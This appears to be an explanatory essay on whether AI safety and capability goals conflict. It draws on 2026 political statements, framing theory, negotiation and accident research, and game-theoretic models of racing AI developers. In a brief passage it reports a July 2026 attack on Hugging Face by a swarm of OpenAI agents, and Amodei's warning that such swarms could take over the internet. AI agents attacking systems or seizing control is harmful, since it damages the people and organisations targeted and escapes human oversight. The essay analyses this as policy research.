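# Do AI safety and AI capability goals conflict? The evidence, and the part played by framing

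## What a conflict between safety and capability goals would be, and what framing means

AI safety is the work and rules meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm from misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Politicians, companies and researchers disagree about whether it hinders making AI more capable. Some say that safety rules slow AI development and give rivals an advantage. Others say that there is no need to choose between safety and capability.

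US politicians repeated both claims in the same week of November 2026. On 19 November President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes anything to "control and stifle SI" (SI is "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposes "robust" regulation, but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the word as "globalist", which would be a narrower objection, aimed at international rules. Three days later US state governors published bipartisan principles for governing AI, which the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) presented as a way to ensure safety and promote innovation together. Townhall's *Governors Admit They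 Don't Understand AI* (2026) quotes Governor Spencer Cox of Utah as saying, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety."

Europeans have made the same argument. *Regulate or stagnate*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations shortly after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, called the conflict between regulation and innovation "a false one", but it also granted that, in broad terms, overregulation does stifle innovation. The two statements are compatible if they concern different rules or different amounts of regulation. In much of the public argument, it is similarly unclear what is supposed to conflict with what.

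### Capability, safety and the innovation goal

Capability is what an AI system can do, measured by the tasks it completes or its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Safety is less clearly defined. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), applies the term to risks ranging from catastrophic misuse to bias and labour market disruption, and treats protecting the models separately, as AI security. The more measures count as safety, the more likely it is that at least one will conflict with another goal.

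In policy debate, innovation usually takes the place of capability as the goal. Innovation here means faster development, wider adoption, or national or commercial leadership. Trump was talking about national rank when he said in a television interview that he did not mind guardrails but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. At a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the head of a technology trade association wanted safety requirements without unnecessary barriers to AI "development and adoption", which are two separate aims. Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that "victory" in the global AI race means that advanced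 AI spreads rapidly through firms across the economy.

It is possible to achieve one of these goals without the others. Ball's example is Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic trained and then declined to release generally because of its hacking abilities, so Anthropic had the capability but most would-be users did not. A country can also improve its rank by holding others back. Business Standard reported that, in the days before the Shenzhen speech, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. Such a rule may widen the American lead without making any American model better. So a finding that a safety rule delays adoption does not establish that it lowers capability. Similarly, safety training that leaves benchmark scores intact could still harm a company's market position.

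### What a trade-off is

A trade-off is a situation in which more of one goal can be had only by accepting less of another. The standard way to picture it is a curve of the best attainable combinations. Take an invented example. A company has six months and a fixed budget to prepare a model, and its engineers test the model on 100 useful tasks and on 100 attempts to misuse it. With the best methods known, the company could reach any of these results (all the numbers are made up):

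| Misuse attempts resisted | Most tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 60 | 90 |
| 70 | 88 |
| 80 | 84 |
| 90 | 75 |
| 98 | 55 |

A company whose model resists 80 misuse attempts and completes 84 tasks faces a trade-off if it must give up nine tasks to resist ten more attempts. The size of the trade-off varies along the curve. Going from 60 to 70 attempts resisted means giving up two tasks, while going from 90 to 98 means giving up twenty.

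Now suppose the company's actual model resists 65 attempts and completes 78 tasks. Its filter blocks harmless chemistry homework and lets some dangerous requests through. The company is below the curve, because a better filter could raise the scores to 80 and 84. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that advances at least one goal and sets back none.

The company could also make the clumsy filter stricter and end up at 90 and 75, with more safety than before but three fewer tasks completed. An onlooker who saw only this change might conclude that safety reduces capability, even though the company could have improved both. A drop in one score therefore does not prove that the company was on the curve. If both scores rise, the company must have been below the curve, unless the curve itself moved in the meantime. Research can move the curve, so a better training method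 found next year might make 90 and 86 possible.

In these terms, people who say that rules stifle AI are claiming that developers are on or near the curve. People who speak of a false choice are claiming that developers are well below it, or that the curve will move. The curve is useful for sorting these claims, even though nobody has drawn the real one and nobody is likely to draw it exactly, since neither capability nor safety has a single agreed scale.

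### One model, one firm, one country

The scores in the example belong to a single model, and a conflict at that level would mean that training a system to be safer makes it worse at its tasks. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, a term that also covers the money and time spent. We have no strong reason in principle to expect the loss every time. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Daniel Castro argues that a more capable system can do more harm but may also be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints. He offers no measurements to show that this happens. His argument is notable mainly because he opposes slowing AI down. He denies the conflict, as the governors do, but draws nearly the opposite lesson for policy.

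When a firm has rivals, three extra months of testing might leave its model's scores unchanged, or improve them, and still lose the firm customers who sign up elsewhere in the meantime. If every rival waited as long, most of that loss would disappear. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow the growth of capability so that safety work could keep up, which he called pacing. Sam Altman of the rival company OpenAI agreed, writing in a post that "Pacing will be well worth this cost" (quoted in Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He also asked for government help with international coordination. Altman's position fits neither of the slogans, because he accepts that pacing has drawbacks and still thinks it worthwhile.

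At the national level, the worry is that American developers might all wait while Chinese ones do not. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, gave this as his reason for rejecting a pause. His Democratic colleague Ted Lieu also ruled out slowing down. Yet both want to require developers to keep a "kill switch". Lieu's bill would make developers maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain systems, report incidents and preserve records for investigators. He says it would not dictate how anyone builds a model. Complying would probably cost developers some money, but the requirement is very different from a moratorium. Whether safety conflicts with national leadership therefore depends heavily on the safety measure.

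Safety might also help a country's position by building public trust. The governors argued that the United States will not win the AI race unless the public has faith in the technology's safety. Wiaterek and colleagues make a similar case for poorer countries, using the example of M-PESA, a Kenyan payment service. They say its security and institutional backing reassured users and led to wide adoption. The mechanism is plausible, but one successful payment service, with no comparison to a less secure competitor, is weak evidence about AI.

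### This release and the next ten years

The timing of gains in safety and capability matters as much as their level. A company that postpones a release immediately loses sales and use, while any gain comes later and is harder to see. Observer's opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes to keep most of that gain with smaller losses by separating development from deployment, as with medicines. Laboratories would keep advancing capability, but new models would have to pass thorough testing before wide release. This would do little about harms that arise inside the laboratory before any release. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's own agents was roughly this kind of harm.

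Over ten years, the effect could reverse. Boak reported that Amodei wrote that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. A disaster on that scale would presumably also set back adoption, and perhaps research, in which case caution now would serve both goals later. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a smaller precedent, a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. Castro argues, by contrast, that holding capability back might leave researchers with worse tools and the world less safe, because they use capable AI to hunt for vulnerabilities and test safeguards.

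Both are forecasts that are hard to check in advance. But someone can believe without contradiction that a rule reduces capability in this release and increases it over a decade. Conversely, a rule that appears to have little effect on capability today could entrench a few large firms and slow progress for years.

### The case that progress and safety can go together

The best-known statement that people need not choose between AI safety and progress was written in 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its authors were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, which studies the risks and impacts of AI. They argue that progress, safety and democratic participation each do damage when pursued alone. Progress at full speed brings risks that nobody is ready to handle. Putting safety above everything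 else could mean withholding the code of powerful models, which would concentrate power in a few companies. Democratic participation without limits could put destructive technology in everyone's hands.

Bengio and Privitera propose four policies, which they argue are compatible and together support all three values. First, governments would invest in beneficial uses of existing AI and put the safety burden on the makers of the large underlying models, so that a three-person start-up doesn't have to carry it. Second, they would pay for a large research effort on trustworthy AI. Third, they would bring AI under democratic oversight. Fourth, they would monitor progress by tracking the chips used for training and requiring outside experts to test new models.

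In terms of the curve, this means that governments were below it in 2023 and that Pareto improvements were available. The claim is persuasive for research money, since billions of dollars a year were going into more powerful AI and a tiny sum into making it safe. It is weaker for the last policy, which pairs chip tracking with licences so that only certified laboratories could train the next generation of models. A laboratory that failed to get a licence would lose capability. The essay also concedes that it might at some point become necessary to slow or pause certain kinds of AI development worldwide, which reintroduces a trade-off at high levels of risk. The essay makes a good case that governments had not taken the steps that would have sacrificed little capability, but that is a weaker claim than "we do not have to choose".

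Bengio and Privitera also offer a reason why people see more conflict than there is, which they call false polarization. In false polarization, people overestimate how much they disagree, harden their rhetoric in response, and so drive each other further apart. Testing this claim requires an account of framing, because the claim is about perception and language.

### What framing means

Issue framing is presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out, which can change how people judge it. The usual starting point is *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In Entman's account, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. Trump's remarks on China do several of these. The problem is falling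 behind, regulation would cause it, and the remedy is to refuse regulation. Descriptions of AI as a contest that one side must win are known as the race frame. For the governors, the problem is public distrust, and the remedy is to protect people while promoting the technology. Entman stresses that omissions matter as much as inclusions, and here Trump omits the harm an accident would do, while Cox omits the drawbacks of protection.

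Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory*, their review of 2007, look at the same process from the side of the audience. For them framing is how people come to a particular conception of an issue, or rethink the one they had. They use a simple model in which a person's attitude is a weighted sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the person thinks a proposal is on one dimension, and each w is how much that dimension counts, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a voter rates a testing rule at +6 for safety and −4 for innovation. With equal weights, the attitude is 3 − 2 = +1, and the voter is mildly in favour. After a week of speeches about China, innovation weighs 0.7 and safety 0.3, so the attitude becomes 1.8 − 2.8 = −1. The voter now opposes the rule, even though their beliefs about what it does haven't changed.

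This is emphasis framing, in which speakers stress different considerations. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently depending on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or public safety. In equivalency framing, which is stricter, the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. The classic case, which Entman retells, is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the options were described this way, 72% chose the certain one. When the experimenters described that same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

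The two kinds of framing effect call for different conclusions. Someone who reverses a choice because "200 saved" has become "400 die" is being inconsistent, but someone who turns against an AI rule after hearing that it may delay medical tools is responding to a consideration that may be true and important. Nearly all public talk about AI safety and innovation is emphasis framing, the second kind. So an experiment in which a frame changes opinion on AI rules shows that opinion can be changed, but not whether the conflict described in the frame exists.

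### Evidence for a real conflict, and for one that framing produces

A real conflict between safety and capability goals should show up in outcomes, however people describe it. For a model, there is a conflict if, of two versions that differ only in their safety training, the safer one does worse even with the best methods available. For a firm, there is a conflict if developers who wait lose revenue, staff or position to those who do not. For a country, there is a conflict if investment, adoption or technical progress falls after a safety rule takes effect, relative to similar places without the rule. In each case, the loss must remain after attempts to remove it, because a clumsy filter or a badly drafted law can cause a loss that better design would avoid.

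One sign that framing has produced a conflict is that people's answers change with the wording or emphasis of a question while the facts stay the same. Another is that people estimate the cost of a safety measure at far more than its measured cost. A third is that negotiators who believed their goals were opposed find a package that both sides prefer to the deal they were about to sign. Public statements alone, such as a company's complaint that a rule will cripple it or a governor's assurance that it won't, are weak evidence either way because they aren't measurements of the rule's effect.

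Both kinds of evidence can appear in the same case. In the invented example, gaining the last eight points of safety on the curve means giving up twenty tasks. But the company is below the curve, at 65 and 78, where a better filter would improve both safety and performance. If its managers describe every safety proposal as a choice between the two, they are wrong about their next step, although the choice is real at the far end of the curve. An outside critic who tells them the choice is always false overlooks that trade-off. The managers' belief can also persist, because managers who are sure that any gain in safety must reduce performance have little reason to look for the better filter.

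## Research on competing goals in organisations, negotiation and public policy

Managers who wrongly assume that safety must reduce performance are making a mistake that psychologists have studied for decades, mostly in laboratory negotiations. Industrial accident researchers have described nearly the opposite mistake, in which a firm gives up safety for output without noticing. Neither group was studying AI. Their evidence concerns negotiators, firms and governments, so it is relevant to a country or to a developer competing with rivals, but it can't settle whether safety training lowers a single model's scores.

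### How negotiators miss what they agree on

In distributive bargaining, two parties divide something fixed. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a piece of jewellery, for example, every dollar one saves is a dollar the other loses. In integrative bargaining, the parties can raise the total, either by trading concessions on issues that matter more to one than to the other or by noticing that they want the same thing. The fixed-pie assumption is a negotiator's belief that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, even when the bargain is integrative.

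*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of how accurately negotiators judge the other party's interests and how this affects their results. Most began with a fixed-pie assumption, expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Negotiators who learned about the potential for joint gain usually did so within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. But a substantial number never realised that they had fully compatible interests, and settled for less than both parties could have had. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, the same researchers found the fixed-pie assumption in participants' numerical estimates, ratings and comments while thinking aloud.

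The best figure for how often negotiators miss shared interests comes from a simulation that Thompson ran, described in *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003). Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of the eight issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Even pairs that did agree often believed they had beaten the other side.

Negotiators can overlook a preference they share. For example, an AI company and a regulator might have to agree on how long to test a model before release and how detailed the testing instructions should be. They disagree about how long to test, but both want detailed instructions. The company wants to know in advance what passes, and the regulator wants to compare results across companies.

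| Issue | Option | Points for company | Points for regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing period | 1 month | 60 | 0 |
| Testing period | 2 months | 30 | 30 |
| Testing period | 3 months | 0 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions | Moderately detailed | 20 | 20 |
| Instructions | Fully detailed | 40 | 40 |

Neither side tells the other how many points each outcome is worth to it. The company assumes that officials want brief instructions, which would leave them free to fail a model for any reason. The regulator assumes that the company wants brief instructions because they would leave loopholes. Expecting resistance, they split the difference on both issues, and each gets 30 + 20 = 50 points. Two months of testing with fully detailed instructions would have given each of them 30 + 40 = 70. They would still conflict over testing time, because a third month would then move 30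 points from the company to the regulator, and better communication would not change that.

Thompson and Hastie call this mistake the incompatibility error, and they distinguish it from the fixed-sum error, which makes negotiators overlook trades. Suppose the company cares mostly about its launch date and the regulator mostly about seeing incident reports. If the company assumes the regulator cares just as much about the date, it will not think of offering reports in exchange for an earlier launch. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so correcting one may leave the other in place. Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* and concluded that such agreements are pervasive. They also noted that people sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they know their interests are compatible, so misjudgement is not the whole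 explanation.

People also judge an offer by who makes it. Bazerman describes a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger in which two groups assessed an arms reduction proposal. Among people who were told, correctly, that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union and 28% thought it favoured both sides equally. When the interviewer implied that President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union and 45% thought it favoured both sides equally. Some suspicion is reasonable, since a rival rarely proposes something that hurts it. Congressman Floyd Spence went much further during the Cold War, arguing that any treaty in the Russians' best interests could not be in America's. By that reasoning, no arms treaty would be worth signing. Framing AI development as a race encourages people to draw the same conclusion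 about any AI agreement that China would accept.

These experiments do not show that safety and capability are compatible. Thompson built shared preferences into the simulation, whereas in a dispute over an AI rule nobody has a table of points, and much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the negotiation. The 39% figure may also be too high for official delegations. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that when at least one side was a team, the parties exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned more jointly. Legislators bargaining over an AI bill have staff and months to talk. The laboratory rate could be too low for company executives and campaigners, who have neither advantage and know each other mainly through press statements.

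### How firms drift towards an accident

In hazardous industries the conflict between safety and output is often real, and the people involved underestimate it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on court reports of disasters including the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. He argued that the organisations had moved systematically towards an accident because they were under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive environment, and that the disasters were not a coincidence of independent errors.

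Rasmussen describes work as moving within a space with three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, while staff look for the easiest way to do it, which moves it away from overwork. Both pressures push the work towards the safety limit, and it will probably reach that limit unless something counteracts them.

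The loss of safety goes unseen because of how these pressures combine with the design of the plant:

1. Written procedures cannot foresee every situation, so staff have to improvise, and some of what they try saves time or money. They notice the saving at once.

2. Engineers build several defences against the same accident. When one of them lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so the shortcut seems to cost nothing and becomes normal practice.

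3. People in other departments, under the same pressure, take shortcuts with their own defences. The safety of one crew's shortcut now depends on what all the others have done, which the crew cannot see.

4. Eventually an ordinary variation in somebody's work meets no working defence. Investigators find that this person broke a rule and blame human error, although without that trigger another one would very likely have released the accident later.

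Managers get little warning when safety defences lapse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dangerous situation arises at a plant 100 times a year, and each of three independent defences fails one time in 100. All three fail together once in a million situations, or about once in 10,000 years. If staff let one defence lapse, the expected rate rises to once in 100 years. The plant is now a hundred times more dangerous, but it still has about a 90% chance of running for the next ten years without an accident, so its managers will probably have a decade of good results to point to. If a second defence lapses, they should expect an average of one accident a year.

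Rasmussen traces the 1987 capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge to decisions in several parts of the shipping business. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Operations managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. The crew had developed unsafe routines. Each decision saved something locally, but no one making these decisions could see the overall situation.

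The psychologist James Reason described the same problem as a tension between production and protection in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Production funds protection, so a firm can ruin itself by spending too much on safety as well as too little. But managers can measure output every day, while the only sign of successful protection is that accidents do not happen. Reason also observed that firms tend to use new protection to increase production. His example is the Davy lamp, a safety lamp that allowed mine owners to send coal miners into gas-filled workings that had been too dangerous before, and explosions increased.

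Rasmussen expected the same of wider safety margins in general, because people adapt and use up the margin. Safety campaigns counteract this only for as long as someone keeps them going. He thought the most promising approach was to identify the limits of safe operation, make them visible to workers, and let workers practise near them. This might also improve output, because working close to a known limit can be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. If he was right, some firms are below the curve of best attainable combinations because they do not know where the danger starts. The Porter hypothesis, a broader and more contested claim of this type, holds that well-designed regulation can prompt innovations that offset its cost.

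Rasmussen's evidence is limited because he reasons back from disasters. Accident reports do not show how many firms faced the same pressure and stayed safe, so his account is more convincing as a description of a mechanism than as a forecast for any one company. The mechanism probably carries over to AI developers, who also compete, face deadlines and rely on several layers of safeguards. Reason's point about conversion may apply as well. A developer can use a better misuse filter to release a more dangerous model, in which case safety research raises capability and leaves the risk roughly where it was.

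Learning from accidents applies less well to AI. Rasmussen distinguishes three ways of managing risk, depending on how often accidents happen. Firms count small workplace injuries and watch the trend. Engineers improve designs after the latest air crash or hotel fire. Nuclear meltdowns must be so rare that past ones cannot guide design, so engineers have to predict the risk from a model of the plant and the failure rates of its separate defences. AI developers can use the first two methods for common faults such as wrong answers or leaked data. A catastrophic loss of control requires the third, because feedback from the first case could come too late.

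The nuclear method may not work for AI either. It suits a well-defined hazard in a stable plant, and Rasmussen wrote that such analysis was still a research problem for less structured systems. AI models change every few months. Their safeguards may also not fail independently, since a capable system that defeats one might use the same ability against the rest, and then the multiplication in the example above is no longer valid. Rasmussen also reports that the US regulatory process typically needed 6–10 years to develop adequate detailed rules, which was one reason for relying on a general duty clause. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards but lets them choose how. A similar duty could keep up with AI more easily, although it would not cover hazards too new to be recognised.

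### How governments handle conflicting values

When two goals really conflict, the textbook response is to weigh them against each other and choose a balance, as a speed limit does with travel time and road deaths. In *Managing value conflict in public policy*, Thacher and Rein (2004) argue that balancing is only one of the strategies governments use, and they describe three others.

One way to handle competing goals is to emphasise first one and then the other. US drug regulation has alternated in this way between stricter safeguards and faster access. Congress demanded stronger proof of safety and effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. During the AIDS epidemic, patients pressed for faster access, and regulators created quicker routes to approval. After the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn in 2004 over heart risks, Congress gave the regulator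 new powers to monitor drugs already on sale.

Governments can also assign each value to a separate institution. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then abolished it and gave the safety role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so that officials judging a reactor no longer had to promote the industry.

The remaining strategy is to collect past cases of similar conflicts and consult them. For example, a hospital ethics committee might ask whether a patient who refuses treatment is more like one whose refusal it respected or more like one who was too confused to decide. The committee can then reach a decision without having to settle how many years of life freedom is worth.

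Thacher and Rein argue that each of these strategies can be rational in some institutional contexts. Rational policy therefore does not always require values to be commensurable, or measurable on a common scale. Chong and Druckman's weighted-sum model of attitudes assumes such a scale, since it adds points for safety to points for innovation. A government that cannot say how many months of AI progress a given reduction in risk is worth may still have a defensible way to proceed.

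Of the three approaches, separate institutions seem the easiest to apply to AI, although they move the conflict up to whoever sets the budgets and powers of both bodies. Alternation is riskier because it corrects an excess only after it has done harm, which is tolerable only if society can recover. Thalidomide led to better rules, but too late for the children it had already injured. Consulting past cases is of limited use for the most capable models, because few cases resemble the disasters people fear most.

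### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also support the same measure for different reasons without resolving their deeper disagreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They say it suits cases where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one of its achievements.

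Stix and Maas describe two communities within AI policy, one worried mainly about near-term harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, the other about long-term dangers from far more capable systems. They argue that the trade-offs between these concerns are often exaggerated and that a perceived split can become self-fulfilling. Both groups could support rules against AI-enabled disinformation, for example, or limits on military AI. The argument is plausible, but Stix and Maas call their map of the disagreements an indicative sketch and suggest interviews and surveys to improve it. Both groups also want AI to do less harm, so the argument does not show whether people who put safety first and people who put capability first exaggerate their differences.

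The method may still help those two camps. Someone who fears catastrophic misuse and someone who fears losing the AI race to China could both support strict protection against the theft of a company's models, without agreeing on how dangerous the models are. They have no such overlap on a proposal to pause development, because they disagree about the measure itself.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out the reasons for it may break down when circumstances change, and nobody can predict where. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst case they describe is an agreement on a vague principle, such as the idea that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which hides the dispute and commits nobody to act. They recommend tying such agreements to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety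 tests.

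## Models and a laboratory experiment on racing developers

AI developers who agree completely about the dangers can still take more risk than any of them wants. If precautions slow a developer down, it has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem since at least 2013, and in 2026 two researchers tested a version of it in an experiment. This evidence applies to competing firms and, more tentatively, to countries. It cannot show whether safety training makes an individual AI model worse, because most of the mathematical models assume that safety and speed compete.

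### Why the leader gives up safety

Much of the later work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

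A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's win, and ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). For any enmity below 1, every team would rather see a rival win safely than see a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader can work out how much safety it can afford by following the second team's reasoning:

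1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It has to make up the gap in capability by taking fewer precautions.

2. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of winning without a disaster.

3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.

4. The second team therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

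The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, so it goes up to that limit:

winner's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. Overtaking and conceding are then each worth 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to cut its own precautions further. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.4 to the second team and conceding only 0.3, so the leader would lose the race. With the same lead and enmity of 0.25, the winner's safety rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 20%.

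Adding competitors usually raises the probability of disaster, because it makes a close race more likely. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). With μ = 0.5 and enmity of 1, the average probability of disaster is 83% for two teams and 92% for five.

Enmity is easier to change than the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of an extremely large profit to good causes. If every team valued those causes as highly as its own victory, a pledge of half the prize would halve the effective enmity. In the example above, that would raise the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If the teams regarded the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, safety would rise only to 0.64. Bova and colleagues found that firms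 would often gain by joining such a scheme, and would gain most when the race was most dangerous. The scheme's weak point is enforcement, since it might be hard to hold a company to a contract when it had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the risk in the two-team example would be 75% instead of 83%, because nobody would know that a rival was close behind. However, in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees winning the race. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and cut safety drastically, but they may also discover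 that they are far apart and compete less.

### Cheaper computing and cheaper safety

The teams in that model cannot buy capability. Real developers can, mainly by buying compute (the chips and data centre time they use to train and run models). Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its safety depends on both kinds of spending:

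performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of no disaster. The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

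Cheaper compute lets developers buy more of it for both purposes. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster buys four times as much compute for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 85%. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the chance drops to 67%. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical developers, cheaper compute makes the outcome safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

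Subsidies also have uneven effects. Jensen and colleagues considered cheaper compute for one developer, which can spend the saving on safety or on performance. A small subsidy can raise the risk because it intensifies the race. A very large one brings the risk close to zero, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing the race. This last result depends on the prize being the same size however good the winning system is. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake might keep spending on it after its rivals had dropped out.

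A government subsidy for the most careful developer can also backfire. A less cautious rival may cut its precautions to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to compensate. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues examined, subsidising the developer less concerned about a disaster gave the safer result. They reached these conclusions by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of input values, and they describe them as robust observations, not proofs.

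A better training method, for example, might halve the capability a team must give up for each unit of safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader would then give up the same part of its score as before and get twice the safety, up to the maximum. With two teams, the average risk falls from 83% to 67%. All of the gain goes to safety because the teams have no way to turn it into extra capability.

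Developers who can choose their speed can use safety improvements to go faster. Once safety work makes each step less dangerous, going faster adds less risk, while the reward for finishing first stays the same. Mine owners followed the same logic when they used the Davy lamp to expand production. Making safety easier to achieve should therefore reduce risk less when a small lead brings a larger reward.

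### Two models from 2026 on why firms race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from May 2026, presents a closely related model. In the model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

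Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A firm that dropped out would presumably still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused. With fewer firms than the critical number, they can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The researchers conclude that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can each help in some circumstances. Outside the model, mergers have the drawback of concentrating power over AI in fewer companies.

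*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time between two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to raise its capability, from zero to a maximum rate. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls and that is slower than the maximum. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

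Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that start level advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are at intermediate levels of risk.

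The boundaries between these cases have a simple interpretation. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, β the rate at which it falls with the rival's, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of the maximum speed:

lower boundary = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper boundary = (1 − g)α

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth that the firms get if both speed up. If the danger is below it, the two firms together still gain from going fast. The upper threshold is the extra growth that a firm gets by speeding up alone. If the danger is above it, the danger outweighs even the gain from speeding up alone.

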